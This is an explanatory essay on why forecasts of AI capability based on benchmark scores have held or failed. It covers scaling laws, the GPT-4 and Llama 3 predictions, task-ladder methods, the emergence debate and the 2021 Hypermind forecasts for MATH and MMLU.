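# Why some benchmark-based forecasts of AI capability held and others failed

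## What does it mean to extrapolate from a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Researchers first built benchmarks to measure progress on narrow problems such as reading handwritten digits. People now also use the scores to make forecasts. A developer wants to estimate how well a larger model will do before paying to train it. A government wants to estimate what AI systems will be able to do in two years, and a hospital may want to know whether a system that passes medical exams would be useful on a ward. Some of these forecasts came true, but others greatly overestimated or underestimated what the systems could do.

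### The parts of a benchmark

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, and the test set is made up of the items that count towards the score. The metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a number, in the simplest case the percentage of right answers. For GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of grade-school maths problems, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (word problems with a short free answer) and the metric (an exact match with the correct answer). People want to know about the phenomenon, but they can only run the task and calculate the metric.

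Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the design to the late 1980s. After years of funding translation and vision research that made grand promises, the American defence research agency DARPA began to ask for results on concrete problems, with public training data and a test set that competitors had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now use benchmark scores to support broad claims about general intelligence, the kind of claim that benchmarks once replaced.

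Taken alone, a score supports only a modest inference. The benchmark yields an average error over the items that happen to be in the test set,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ an item, yᵢ its correct answer, ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer and n the number of items. What one would like to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the items that the same source could have supplied. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the step from the first quantity to the second: the test items are independent of the model (nobody trained on them), they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The last condition is easy to put in numbers. A model that gets 70% on 100 items has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and on 1,000 items the margin shrinks to about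 three.

Any claim that goes beyond further items from the benchmark's source is an extrapolation. The task or use that the forecast is about is its target task, and extrapolating to it requires assumptions that can't be derived from the score.

### How a language model comes by its score

Most of these forecasts concern language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable weights set during training. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The loss falls in a fairly regular way as developers add computing power and data, and researchers describe this pattern with formulas called scaling laws.

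A freshly pretrained model does not reliably do what users ask. Developers therefore train it further, partly on worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the result. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing power per question. Developers often add software that lets a model use tools or keep notes.

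A benchmark score reflects pretraining, later training and the computing power applied when the model is used, whereas pretraining loss reflects only the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from later training and extra computing power at the time of use, and less from size alone. A forecast that extrapolated scores from model size would have left out both. The volume of training text also creates a risk of contamination, meaning that the text may include test items or their answers.

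### Four extrapolations

Suppose a developer has scores for several small models on a test of short programming problems. The smallest extrapolation is to predict a larger model's score on the same test. The problems, the metric and the training method stay the same, and the developer assumes only that the relation between size and score in the small models also holds for the larger one.

Forecasting a score on the same test at a later date requires further assumptions. Nobody knows how large next year's models will be or what new methods they will use, so the forecaster must assume something about the pace of investment and invention. The test must also still distinguish between models at that date. MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, is saturated. Current methods classify about 99.87% of its images correctly, which is too close to the maximum for scores to separate good models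 from better ones.

The next step is to extrapolate to a different kind of task, such as from short programming problems to the design of a large program. This works only if the score reflects an ability that the new task also requires, rather than a peculiarity of the test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Scores on a benchmark that borrows those questions don't show how well a model handles awkward numbers. Each question is sound, but the sample leaves out problems that the forecast covers.

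Predicting performance in real use also means assuming that the circumstances will be similar to those of the test. A model may have the ability a job requires and still do poorly because the instructions are vague, the software is unfamiliar, or the metric ignored something users care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this mismatch between tests and real use an "evaluation gap" and finds that performance in tests before release often seems to overstate practical usefulness. Even an accurate estimate of performance in use does not settle whether to deploy the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat that decision as a further inference with its own conditions, including that the decision rule is fair across groups of people and has no harmful side effects on the wider system.

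Not every forecast depends on all four steps. A hospital that wants to use today's model now doesn't need assumptions about next year. But a claim such as "AI will do most bookkeeping by 2029" depends on all four if it is based on current exam scores. If each step had an 80% chance of being sound, independently of the others, all four would be sound about 41% of the time. Real assumptions tend to be correlated, so this figure is only an illustration of how a forecast can look reasonable at every step and still be more likely wrong than right.

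### Level, ranking and slope errors

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the different ways forecasts can go wrong. In this example, three models, released a year apart, take two tests of the same skill.

| Model | Year of release | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 60% | 40% |
| B | 2025 | 70% | 45% |
| C | 2026 | 80% | 50% |

A forecaster who has seen only Test 1 and expects the same scores on Test 2 makes a level error, which for model C is 30 points. The forecaster gets the ranking right, because C beats B and B beats A on both tests. If B had scored 52% on Test 2, above C's 50%, there would also have been a ranking error. The forecaster also makes a slope error, because the models gained ten points a year on Test 1 but only five on Test 2. Even a forecaster who corrected the level by starting from C's 50% would expect the 2027 model to score 60% on Test 2, whereas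 the Test 2 trend gives 55%.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new version with fresh photographs, following the original procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version but ranked in the same order. The drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models, which implies that accuracy had improved somewhat faster on the new photographs than on the original ones. In other tests of image classification, scores also dropped sharply while rankings stayed stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are decent evidence about which model is better but poor evidence about how often a model will be right elsewhere.

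Rankings are not always safe. In 2017 sociologists ran the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how a group of American children would be faring at 15. When the organisers redrew the test set at random from the same data, the winning model for school grades changed more than half the time. The top entries scored so similarly that their order was largely luck. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes to judge a ranking by how well it correlates with the ranking on cases outside the test. A random split of the existing items is the weakest version of that check, so only a failure is informative, and it is strong evidence against the ranking.

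The slope of scores over time needs the most caution. Scores can't exceed 100%, so progress on a test must slow near that limit whatever happens to the underlying ability. A rise from 50% to 60% also may not represent as much improvement as a rise from 85% to 95%. The essay *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* criticizes the practice of plotting scores over time and then looking for speed-ups and turning points in the curve.

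### When a forecast has held

A forecast held if the quantity the forecaster named fell within the margin they gave. A forecast of only how three models would rank has not failed just because all three scored lower than expected. Forecasters often give no margin, and whether the forecast held then depends on how generous the judge is. In those cases, it seems fairest to report the size of the miss without saying whether the forecast held or failed.

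Forecasts that turn out too low get less attention than those that turn out too high, but the logic is the same. In the Fragile Families Challenge, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best entries reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka think these results don't show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, partly because the data described only 4,242 families with 12,942 variables, and partly because a later study of people in their forties reached 0.53 for hourly wages on the same scale. The low scores show that these methods failed with these data. Treating them as a limit means assuming that better methods and better data would not have helped, and the same is true of a low score by an AI system.

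A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily against grass than on a beach. A forecaster who believed that such a classifier could recognise cows in any setting would have correctly predicted that it would do well on more photographs of pastures, but the same belief would have led to a wrong prediction about photographs of beaches. Two mistakes can also cancel out, as when a forecaster overestimates spending on computing power and underestimates the effect of a new training method. Forecasts of this kind count as held, but they are weak evidence that the next one will hold, because whatever made them come true may be absent next time.

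The best-known forecasts are not a representative sample, because writers return to striking cases and have little to say about a routine prediction that came out roughly right. Suppose 20 out of 200 forecasts failed badly. If writers discuss half of the failures and one in twenty of the rest, a reader will see ten failures and nine successes and may conclude that such forecasts are right only about half the time, although 90% of them were fine. The well-known successes are a biased sample too, since a benchmark is unlikely to become a classic if gains on it didn't carry over to other tasks. Readers can therefore use well-known cases to learn how forecasts go right or wrong, but not to estimate how often.

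### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists long ago faced similar questions about intelligence tests and school exams, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their terms. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. For GSM8K, the question is whether it measures mathematical reasoning or mostly reading comprehension. Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts an outcome outside the test. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) takes a warning about criterion validity from clinical trials, where a biomarker can improve while patients get worse. A forecast about another kind of task or about real use depends on criterion validity. Construct validity is a reason to expect criterion validity, because a test that measures the right ability should predict performance on other work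 that needs it.

Bean and colleagues examined how often the makers of benchmarks address these issues. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, narrowed 46,114 papers to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts answer the same 21 questions about each. Just over half of the papers, 53.4%, offered evidence of construct validity. This count is lenient, because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most of the others readers cannot tell whether a difference in ranking is real or noise. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

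Evidence of criterion validity is even rarer. According to the review's main text, 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but the detailed counts in its appendix suggest that most of these made no comparison. Reviewers marked 119 benchmarks as realistic in themselves and only 23, about one in twenty of the sample, as having been compared with results from a more realistic setting. Experts who coded the same paper had moderate agreement, and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But the sample is systematic, unlike the famous cases. Because the review covers benchmarks rather than forecasts, it shows how rarely anyone checks the assumptions, but not how often they fail.

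In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran a kind of check that is usually missing. They gave 23 openly available models four popular common-sense tests and eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as working out what a character in a story wrongly believes. They then tested whether the common-sense scores improved predictions of how an unseen family of models would do on the eight tasks, after controlling for model size and scores on unrelated tests. The scores helped most consistently on two tasks, the one about false beliefs and one about the physical plausibility of stories. The gains were smaller on a third task and depended on the metric on three more. Predictions stayed poor on the last two, which concern sarcasm and social inference. Corrected versions of the four tests mostly preserved the ranking of the models and predicted the other tasks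 no better than the originals. Noise may explain some of the weak results, since the social inference task had only 31 items, and a score near 50% on so few has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. All eight tasks were also multiple-choice test sets, so the experiment tested whether scores predict performance on a different kind of task, but not in real use.

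## Can a large model's scores be predicted from smaller training runs?

Predicting a larger model's score on an existing test is the smallest of the four extrapolations, and the one developers have practiced most. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the result for a model that may need thousands of times more computing power. Forecasts of pretraining loss have been accurate over very large ranges, but forecasts of benchmark scores have been good on some benchmarks and poor on others that look much the same.

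### From compute to loss

Developers measure training compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. A common estimate multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable weights) by the number of tokens in its training text (words or pieces of words), and then by six. The usual scaling law is

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c,

where C is compute and L is the pretraining loss. The constant c is a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would guess some words wrong. The term aC^(−b) is the part of the loss that more compute can remove, and b determines how quickly it shrinks.

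As an invented example, suppose three small models used 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reached losses of 3.200, 2.789 and 2.462. The first tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 0.411 and the second by 0.327, about 80% as much. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 80% as much as the one before. Going from 100 to 1,000,000 units takes four more tenfold increases, which should cut the loss by about 0.26, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13, giving a forecast of 1.70. Continuing the series forever gives the floor, about 1.2. The other constants are roughly a = 2 and b = 0.1.

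The forecast is sensitive to the formula and to noise. A plain power law through the last two points, with no floor, would give 1.50. If noise had raised the middle loss by 0.01, the calculation with the floor would give 1.57. Three runs are therefore far too few in practice, and the small models need careful tuning, since a badly tuned run lands above the curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found estimates from small models unreliable, but concludes that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters, though forecasters must still extrapolate them with care.

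### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction used no partial results from the run, only results from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI describes the prediction as highly accurate but gives no numerical error.

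OpenAI also made a forecast about a benchmark, HumanEval, which consists of short programming problems in Python. A model can write a different program each time it tries, so it has a pass rate on every problem. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of these pass rates and found that the average roughly followed a power law:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k).

The logarithm gives a lot of weight to problems that the model rarely solves. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an ordinary average of 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. On this scale a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress on hard problems is visible long before the ordinary score rises much.

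This time the small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the company registered its predictions before training finished. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

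OpenAI doesn't explain that miss. One possible reason is that the formula for pass rates sets no minimum failure rate, which implies that failures eventually vanish. If models of any size occasionally slip, the predictions will go wrong first on problems where the predicted failure rate is already tiny. OpenAI also left out the 15 hardest problems, noting that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so the method made no prediction for the problems that would have revealed a new ability. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on all of HumanEval. By mid-2024 several models scored around 90%, and the benchmark was approaching saturation.

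OpenAI also reported a benchmark, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have got the sign of the slope wrong. It comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which scores fall as models grow. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees several examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, then has to judge a bet where the outcome and the odds disagree. For instance, a 20% chance of winning $10 and an 80% chance of losing $50 is a bad bet, worth −$38 on average, even if the gambler won. A model that has inferred from the examples that winning bets are good bets will get this wrong. Accuracy fell with size among earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

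### The two-step method

Many benchmarks are multiple choice, and small models often score close to chance on them, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. Developers usually work around this with a two-step procedure, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the traditional approach.

The first step predicts how much probability the large model will give to the correct answers. For each item, the developer takes the probability that a model assigns to the text of the correct answer and calculates its negative logarithm, so that lower is better. The average over the benchmark is the task loss. It can fall steadily while the model is still choosing the wrong options. The second step converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which the developer fits to models whose loss and accuracy are both known. A simple version is

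accuracy = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))),

where g is the score from guessing, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve and k sets its steepness.

On a test with four options, g is 25%. If L₀ is 0.9 and k is 10, losses of 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to accuracies of 28.6%, 45.2%, 79.8% and 96.4%. The loss falls by the same amount each time, but accuracy rises by about 17, then 35, then 17 points. An error of 0.02 in the loss predicted in the first step would shift the accuracy forecast by almost four points in the middle of the curve, but by less than one point at a loss of 0.6.

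Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast of this type for ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. For the first step, Meta used only small models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs, 3,800 times less. For the second step, it added models from the older Llama 2 family. Meta found that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final accuracy, though the paper doesn't say by how much.

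The forecast was easier than the factor of 3,800 suggests. The largest Llama 2 model had used only about 50 times less compute than the new one, so Meta could see much more of the S-shaped curve than its small models alone covered. After post-training, the new model scored 96.9% on ARC-Challenge. If the pretrained model scored anywhere near that, it was on the flat top of the curve, where even a sizeable error in the predicted loss barely changes the predicted score.

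In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters, and used it to predict the benchmark scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two large models combined. The large models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run on the ladder. The paper reports the prediction error for each benchmark, which the table gives as a percentage of the actual score.

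| Benchmark | Subject | Error, 7 billion | Error, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| HellaSwag | How everyday scenes continue | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 9.4% | 11.4% |
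| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 16.9% | 17.5% |

The forecasts for both models were within two percentage points on the first four benchmarks. Over all eight, the average error was about four points. The worst forecast was on ARC-Challenge, where Meta's had done well, so predictability can't depend on the benchmark alone. On both ARC tests, Bhagia and colleagues' ladder predicted too high a loss and therefore too low a score.

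The researchers looked for a warning sign that a developer could check before training the large model. Late in a training run, a model's results on some benchmarks fluctuate from one saved version to the next. For ten benchmarks, including two left out of the main test as too noisy, the researchers compared the size of these fluctuations in the loss with the error of the second step. The correlation was 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter model, but a recalculation from the published figures without Winogrande, where the error was 23.7%, gives only about 0.33. It seems reasonable to distrust a forecast for a noisy benchmark, but there is little evidence that low noise guarantees a good forecast. The number of items in a benchmark probably matters as well. OpenBookQA has only 500, far fewer than MMLU or HellaSwag.

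On Winogrande, the second step missed the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 23.7% even when given the model's true loss. The complete forecast missed by only 8.9% because the first step's error in predicting the loss partly offset the second step's error.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty of predicting scores to how multiple-choice scores are calculated. They followed the calculation item by item for five model families on twelve benchmarks.

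Grading a multiple-choice question starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The grader converts this into an ordinary probability, then rescales the probabilities of the listed options so that they add up to 1, ignoring anything else the model might have written. It marks the model's answer as right if the correct option has the highest probability.

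At each stage, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each item's result tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of items began with a correlation above 0.75. Removing the logarithm did not change the rank correlation, because it leaves the models in the same order. After the rescaling, only about 40% of items were still above 0.75, and the final step, scoring each answer as right or wrong, lowered the share again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

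Scores become harder to predict at the rescaling step because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option item a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 splits evenly among the wrong options, at 0.2 each, but wrong if all of it goes to one of them. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so no curve based on that loss alone can distinguish them.

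A model's loss on the correct answer can improve even as it goes from answering a question correctly to getting it wrong. For example, a small model might give 2% to the correct answer and 1% to the most tempting wrong one, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model that has learned more about the subject might give 6% to the correct answer and 8% to the wrong one. Its loss on the correct answer is much lower, but it now picks the wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, but that at any given probability for the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude. Inverse scaling can arise in a similar way. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, it may occur when a distractor is more probable as text than the correct answer,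 so that larger and more confident models choose it more consistently.

Such accidents may not average out over a whole benchmark. Random errors cancel in a simple average, but accuracy depends on which option the model gives the highest probability. Moving probability from one wrong option to another makes no difference to the score on most items, but on others it changes a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, and there is no reason for these two kinds of change to balance. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each item, but they leave open whether anyone could extrapolate so many noisy trends.

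### Do sudden jumps come from the metric?

Some scores stay near zero or near chance as models grow and then rise steeply. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) summarises the dispute over these "emergent" abilities. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size showed no trend, which would make the later rise impossible to predict from small models. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the choice of metric can produce such jumps.

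On a task with ten-digit answers where only a perfect answer counts, a model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, succeeds on 0.1% of items. At 70% per digit it succeeds on 2.8%, at 90% on 35% and at 99% on 90%. The score barely moves at first and then shoots up, even though the model improves steadily on individual digits. A metric that gave credit for each correct digit would show that progress throughout.

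However, changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some persisted. Schaeffer's own 2024 study with Schoelkopf also limits the earlier argument. It found that the Brier score, a smoother metric based on the probabilities of all the options, did not restore the link with compute once the wrong options had entered the calculation. Du and colleagues proposed a third view in 2024, that scores become predictable only after pretraining loss falls below a certain threshold.

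For a forecaster, the cause of the jump matters less than whether anything measurable changes before it. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier progress by giving models varying amounts of help with each problem, such as a worked solution with some of the words hidden. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, models from a family called Delphi scored close to zero without help until training compute reached about 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. At least on this benchmark, the models were improving at compute levels where the ordinary score was flat. However, showing half the solution changes the task as well as making it easier, so the hinted scores may partly measure the ability to finish someone else's argument.

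The forecast comes from fitting one curve to scores at different levels of compute and help, then using it to predict the score without help. In the best case, van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the score of a model trained with 1,000 times more compute. Their prediction was within three points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. The help here came from a stronger model that influenced the choice of each next word. Across GSM8K and two much harder benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

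That comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the main results cover only combinations of model family and benchmark in which some models scored zero and others did not, which is where ordinary scaling laws have the most trouble. The large models also already existed, so these were tests on past data, unlike OpenAI's registered predictions. Even so, a forecast may now be possible when scores are flat, if the test comes with worked solutions or a stronger model is available to help.

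### How often do benchmark scores scale predictably?

Published successes can't answer this question, because developers choose which forecasts to publish. Lourie and colleagues therefore went through a whole collection of results: the 46 benchmarks that Gadre and colleagues used in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). On 18 of them, or 39%, scores improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five irregular patterns:

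- Inverse: scores fall as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: scores change direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- Noisy: there is a trend, but individual models scatter widely around it.
- Trendless: scores show no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: scores stay flat and then climb steeply, as in the emergence dispute.

The two papers have nearly opposite titles but use the same data. They differ largely because Gadre and colleagues forecast an average over 17 benchmarks, which partly cancels out the oddities of single benchmarks, while Lourie and colleagues looked at each benchmark separately. The result from Gadre and colleagues is reassuring for a developer who wants to know whether a model will be better overall, but not for one who wants to know about a particular ability.

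The 39% figure could also change with larger test sets or a different definition of "irregular". Some of the 46 test sets are small, including one with 103 items and another with 230. Both have a chance level of 25%, so the score of a model that is guessing has a 95% margin of error of about eight and six percentage points respectively. Small models could easily look noisy or trendless on such tests whatever the underlying relation. The breakthrough cases also count as irregular because they don't follow a straight line, though an S-shaped curve might describe them well once scores have begun to climb.

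Lourie and colleagues found a further problem, which larger tests wouldn't fix. To compare models with different training data, researchers need to measure their loss on a common text, known as validation data, and the choice of text can reverse the conclusion. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection. On CoQA, a test of reading comprehension in conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when the validation data was C4, but the C4 models did so when it was code in 100 programming languages. This makes sense because a model can be unusually good or bad at predicting code for reasons that have little to do with conversation.

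Whether a benchmark's scores follow a clear trend also depends on the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten benchmarks that two research groups had both used. CommonsenseQA had a nonmonotonic trend in one group's results and a clean one in the other's. The groups had trained their models and worded the questions differently, and one had offered fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in one set of results only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues had to leave out Social IQa because a version of the testing software contained wrong answers.

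Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, disputed the idea that benchmark scores are inherently unreliable. They work at Apple and could train their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, under one consistent recipe. Instead of going through the loss, they fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α,

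where Q is accuracy on a scale that runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score. If Q is 30% and a tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, the next three values are 55%, 74% and 86%. The formula can therefore produce an S-shaped curve with only two constants.

Krajewski and colleagues tested the direct fit on 12 popular benchmarks, using runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs to predict models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct fit was off by 1.5 points on average and two-step methods by 4.4 to 4.7. The two-step curves often fitted the small models better but predicted the large ones worse, which Krajewski and colleagues attribute to errors in the first step growing in the second. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports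 that validation losses fit accuracy on 14 benchmarks with low error, but this result calls for caution because a good fit to models already measured is weaker evidence than a correct forecast.

Abandoning the two-step method would be premature. Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy in a single step and missed by more than 30 points on average, but they extrapolated by a factor of 80 to 200 rather than less than seven, and from much smaller models. Direct fits may work well only over short distances, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods over a range as long as OpenAI's or Meta's.

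In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), who include all three researchers behind the 39% count, replaced simple formulas with a small neural network. They trained it on records of 144 training runs so that it could learn the various shapes that score curves take. The network uses a model's scores during the first 20% of a training run, along with its loss on individual words, to predict its scores for the rest of the run. Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for ordinary S-shaped curves. The comparison favored the curves, because their predictions used the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

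The network's 80% uncertainty ranges were also close to accurate, containing the true score 77.6% of the time. When Hu and colleagues used the network to pick the better of two training runs early on, it was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curves.

Some of the low error reflects easy targets. The results list nine benchmarks plus MMLU, whose 57 subjects would account for the rest of the 66. Small models differ so little on MMLU that always predicting the average score from the training records would have missed by only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. On BoolQ the network missed by 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 from predicting the average. About 90% of the improvement over the S-shaped curves came from the network's flexibility and its access to earlier scores in the same run. A developer who has trained only small models wouldn't have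 those scores.

These replies show that careful forecasters can keep errors to about two points over a five- to sevenfold increase in compute. They don't refute the count by Lourie and colleagues, who covered a wider and more unusual set of benchmarks and asked whether any simple relation existed. They also don't show how many benchmarks would stay predictable over the thousandfold range of the HumanEval forecast.

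### What the successful forecasts had in common

The successful forecasts mostly kept to one training recipe. OpenAI, Bhagia and colleagues, and Krajewski and colleagues all predicted a large model's scores from small models trained the same way, and Meta departed from this only in its second step. When Krajewski and colleagues switched their training data to C4 alone, scores on general knowledge still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Compute no longer helped predict those scores, because the models could not learn the skills from that data. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the errors of S-shaped curves were about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of the familiar kind.

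Loss on general text is a poor guide across developers for the same reason. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. Ranking the models by loss on web text gave an average correlation of only 0.36 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ranking them by how well they predicted the successive words of solutions written by stronger models raised this to 0.81. Similar measures roughly halved the error in forecasting scores later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute. Loss therefore seems more useful when measured on text that resembles the work on the test, although ranking existing models is not the same as predicting a future model's score.

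Most of these forecasts are also for models straight out of pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training can substantially shift benchmark scores without any change in pretraining compute. More of the gains now come after pretraining, so a correct forecast for the pretrained model explains less of the finished model's score than it did in 2023.

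The small and large models have to take the same test in the same format. Bhagia and colleagues scored each option by the probability the model assigned to its text. If a model instead sees all the options and has to reply with a letter, it scores no better than chance until it has several billion parameters, even on the same questions. The largest model in their ladder had 1.3 billion, so the ladder would have provided almost no information about scores in the second format.

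Forecasts also work best when the metric captures small improvements and the test items are neither far too hard nor too easy for the small models. OpenAI used the logarithm of the pass rate and excluded the hardest problems, and its predictions were least accurate on the easiest ones. Krajewski and colleagues discarded runs that scored less than five points above chance. Hints can make a test usable for weaker models, but there is no comparable remedy for a saturated test, which can't measure further progress.

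All of these methods need small models' results on the benchmark in question, or at least worked solutions to its items. Hu and colleagues came closest to an exception. They withheld 13 of the 66 tasks when training their network, and its error on those tasks was no higher, but it was still given each model's early scores on them before predicting the later ones. A kind of task that nobody has yet turned into a test has no early scores. A forecaster would have to assume that some existing benchmark can stand in for it, and a scaling law fitted to that benchmark is no evidence that it can.

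## How accurate have forecasts of future benchmark scores been?

Scaling laws help developers who already know which model they will build, but people who forecast scores for a later date mostly extend the recent trend. Their errors have ranged from less than one percentage point to almost 40.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of several benchmark scores from the forecasting company Hypermind. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from American high-school math competitions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The best model then scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected top scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU at the end of June 2022. The actual top scores were 50.3% and 67.5%.

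The MATH score came from Minerva, which Google published in the last days of the forecast period. Google took its language model PaLM, which scored 8.8%, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, which raised the score to 33.6%. Google then had the model attempt each problem many times and used the most common answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. PaLM on its own scored below the forecast, so the forecasters weren't far off about what a larger model would do, but they missed the effect of the extra training and the repeated attempts.

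The MMLU score came from DeepMind's Chinchilla. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had scored 60.0%, already a little above the forecast. For Chinchilla, DeepMind used about the same compute but made the model a quarter the size and trained it on more than four times as much text, which added 7.5 points. A forecaster who looked only at compute would have had no reason to expect that gain.

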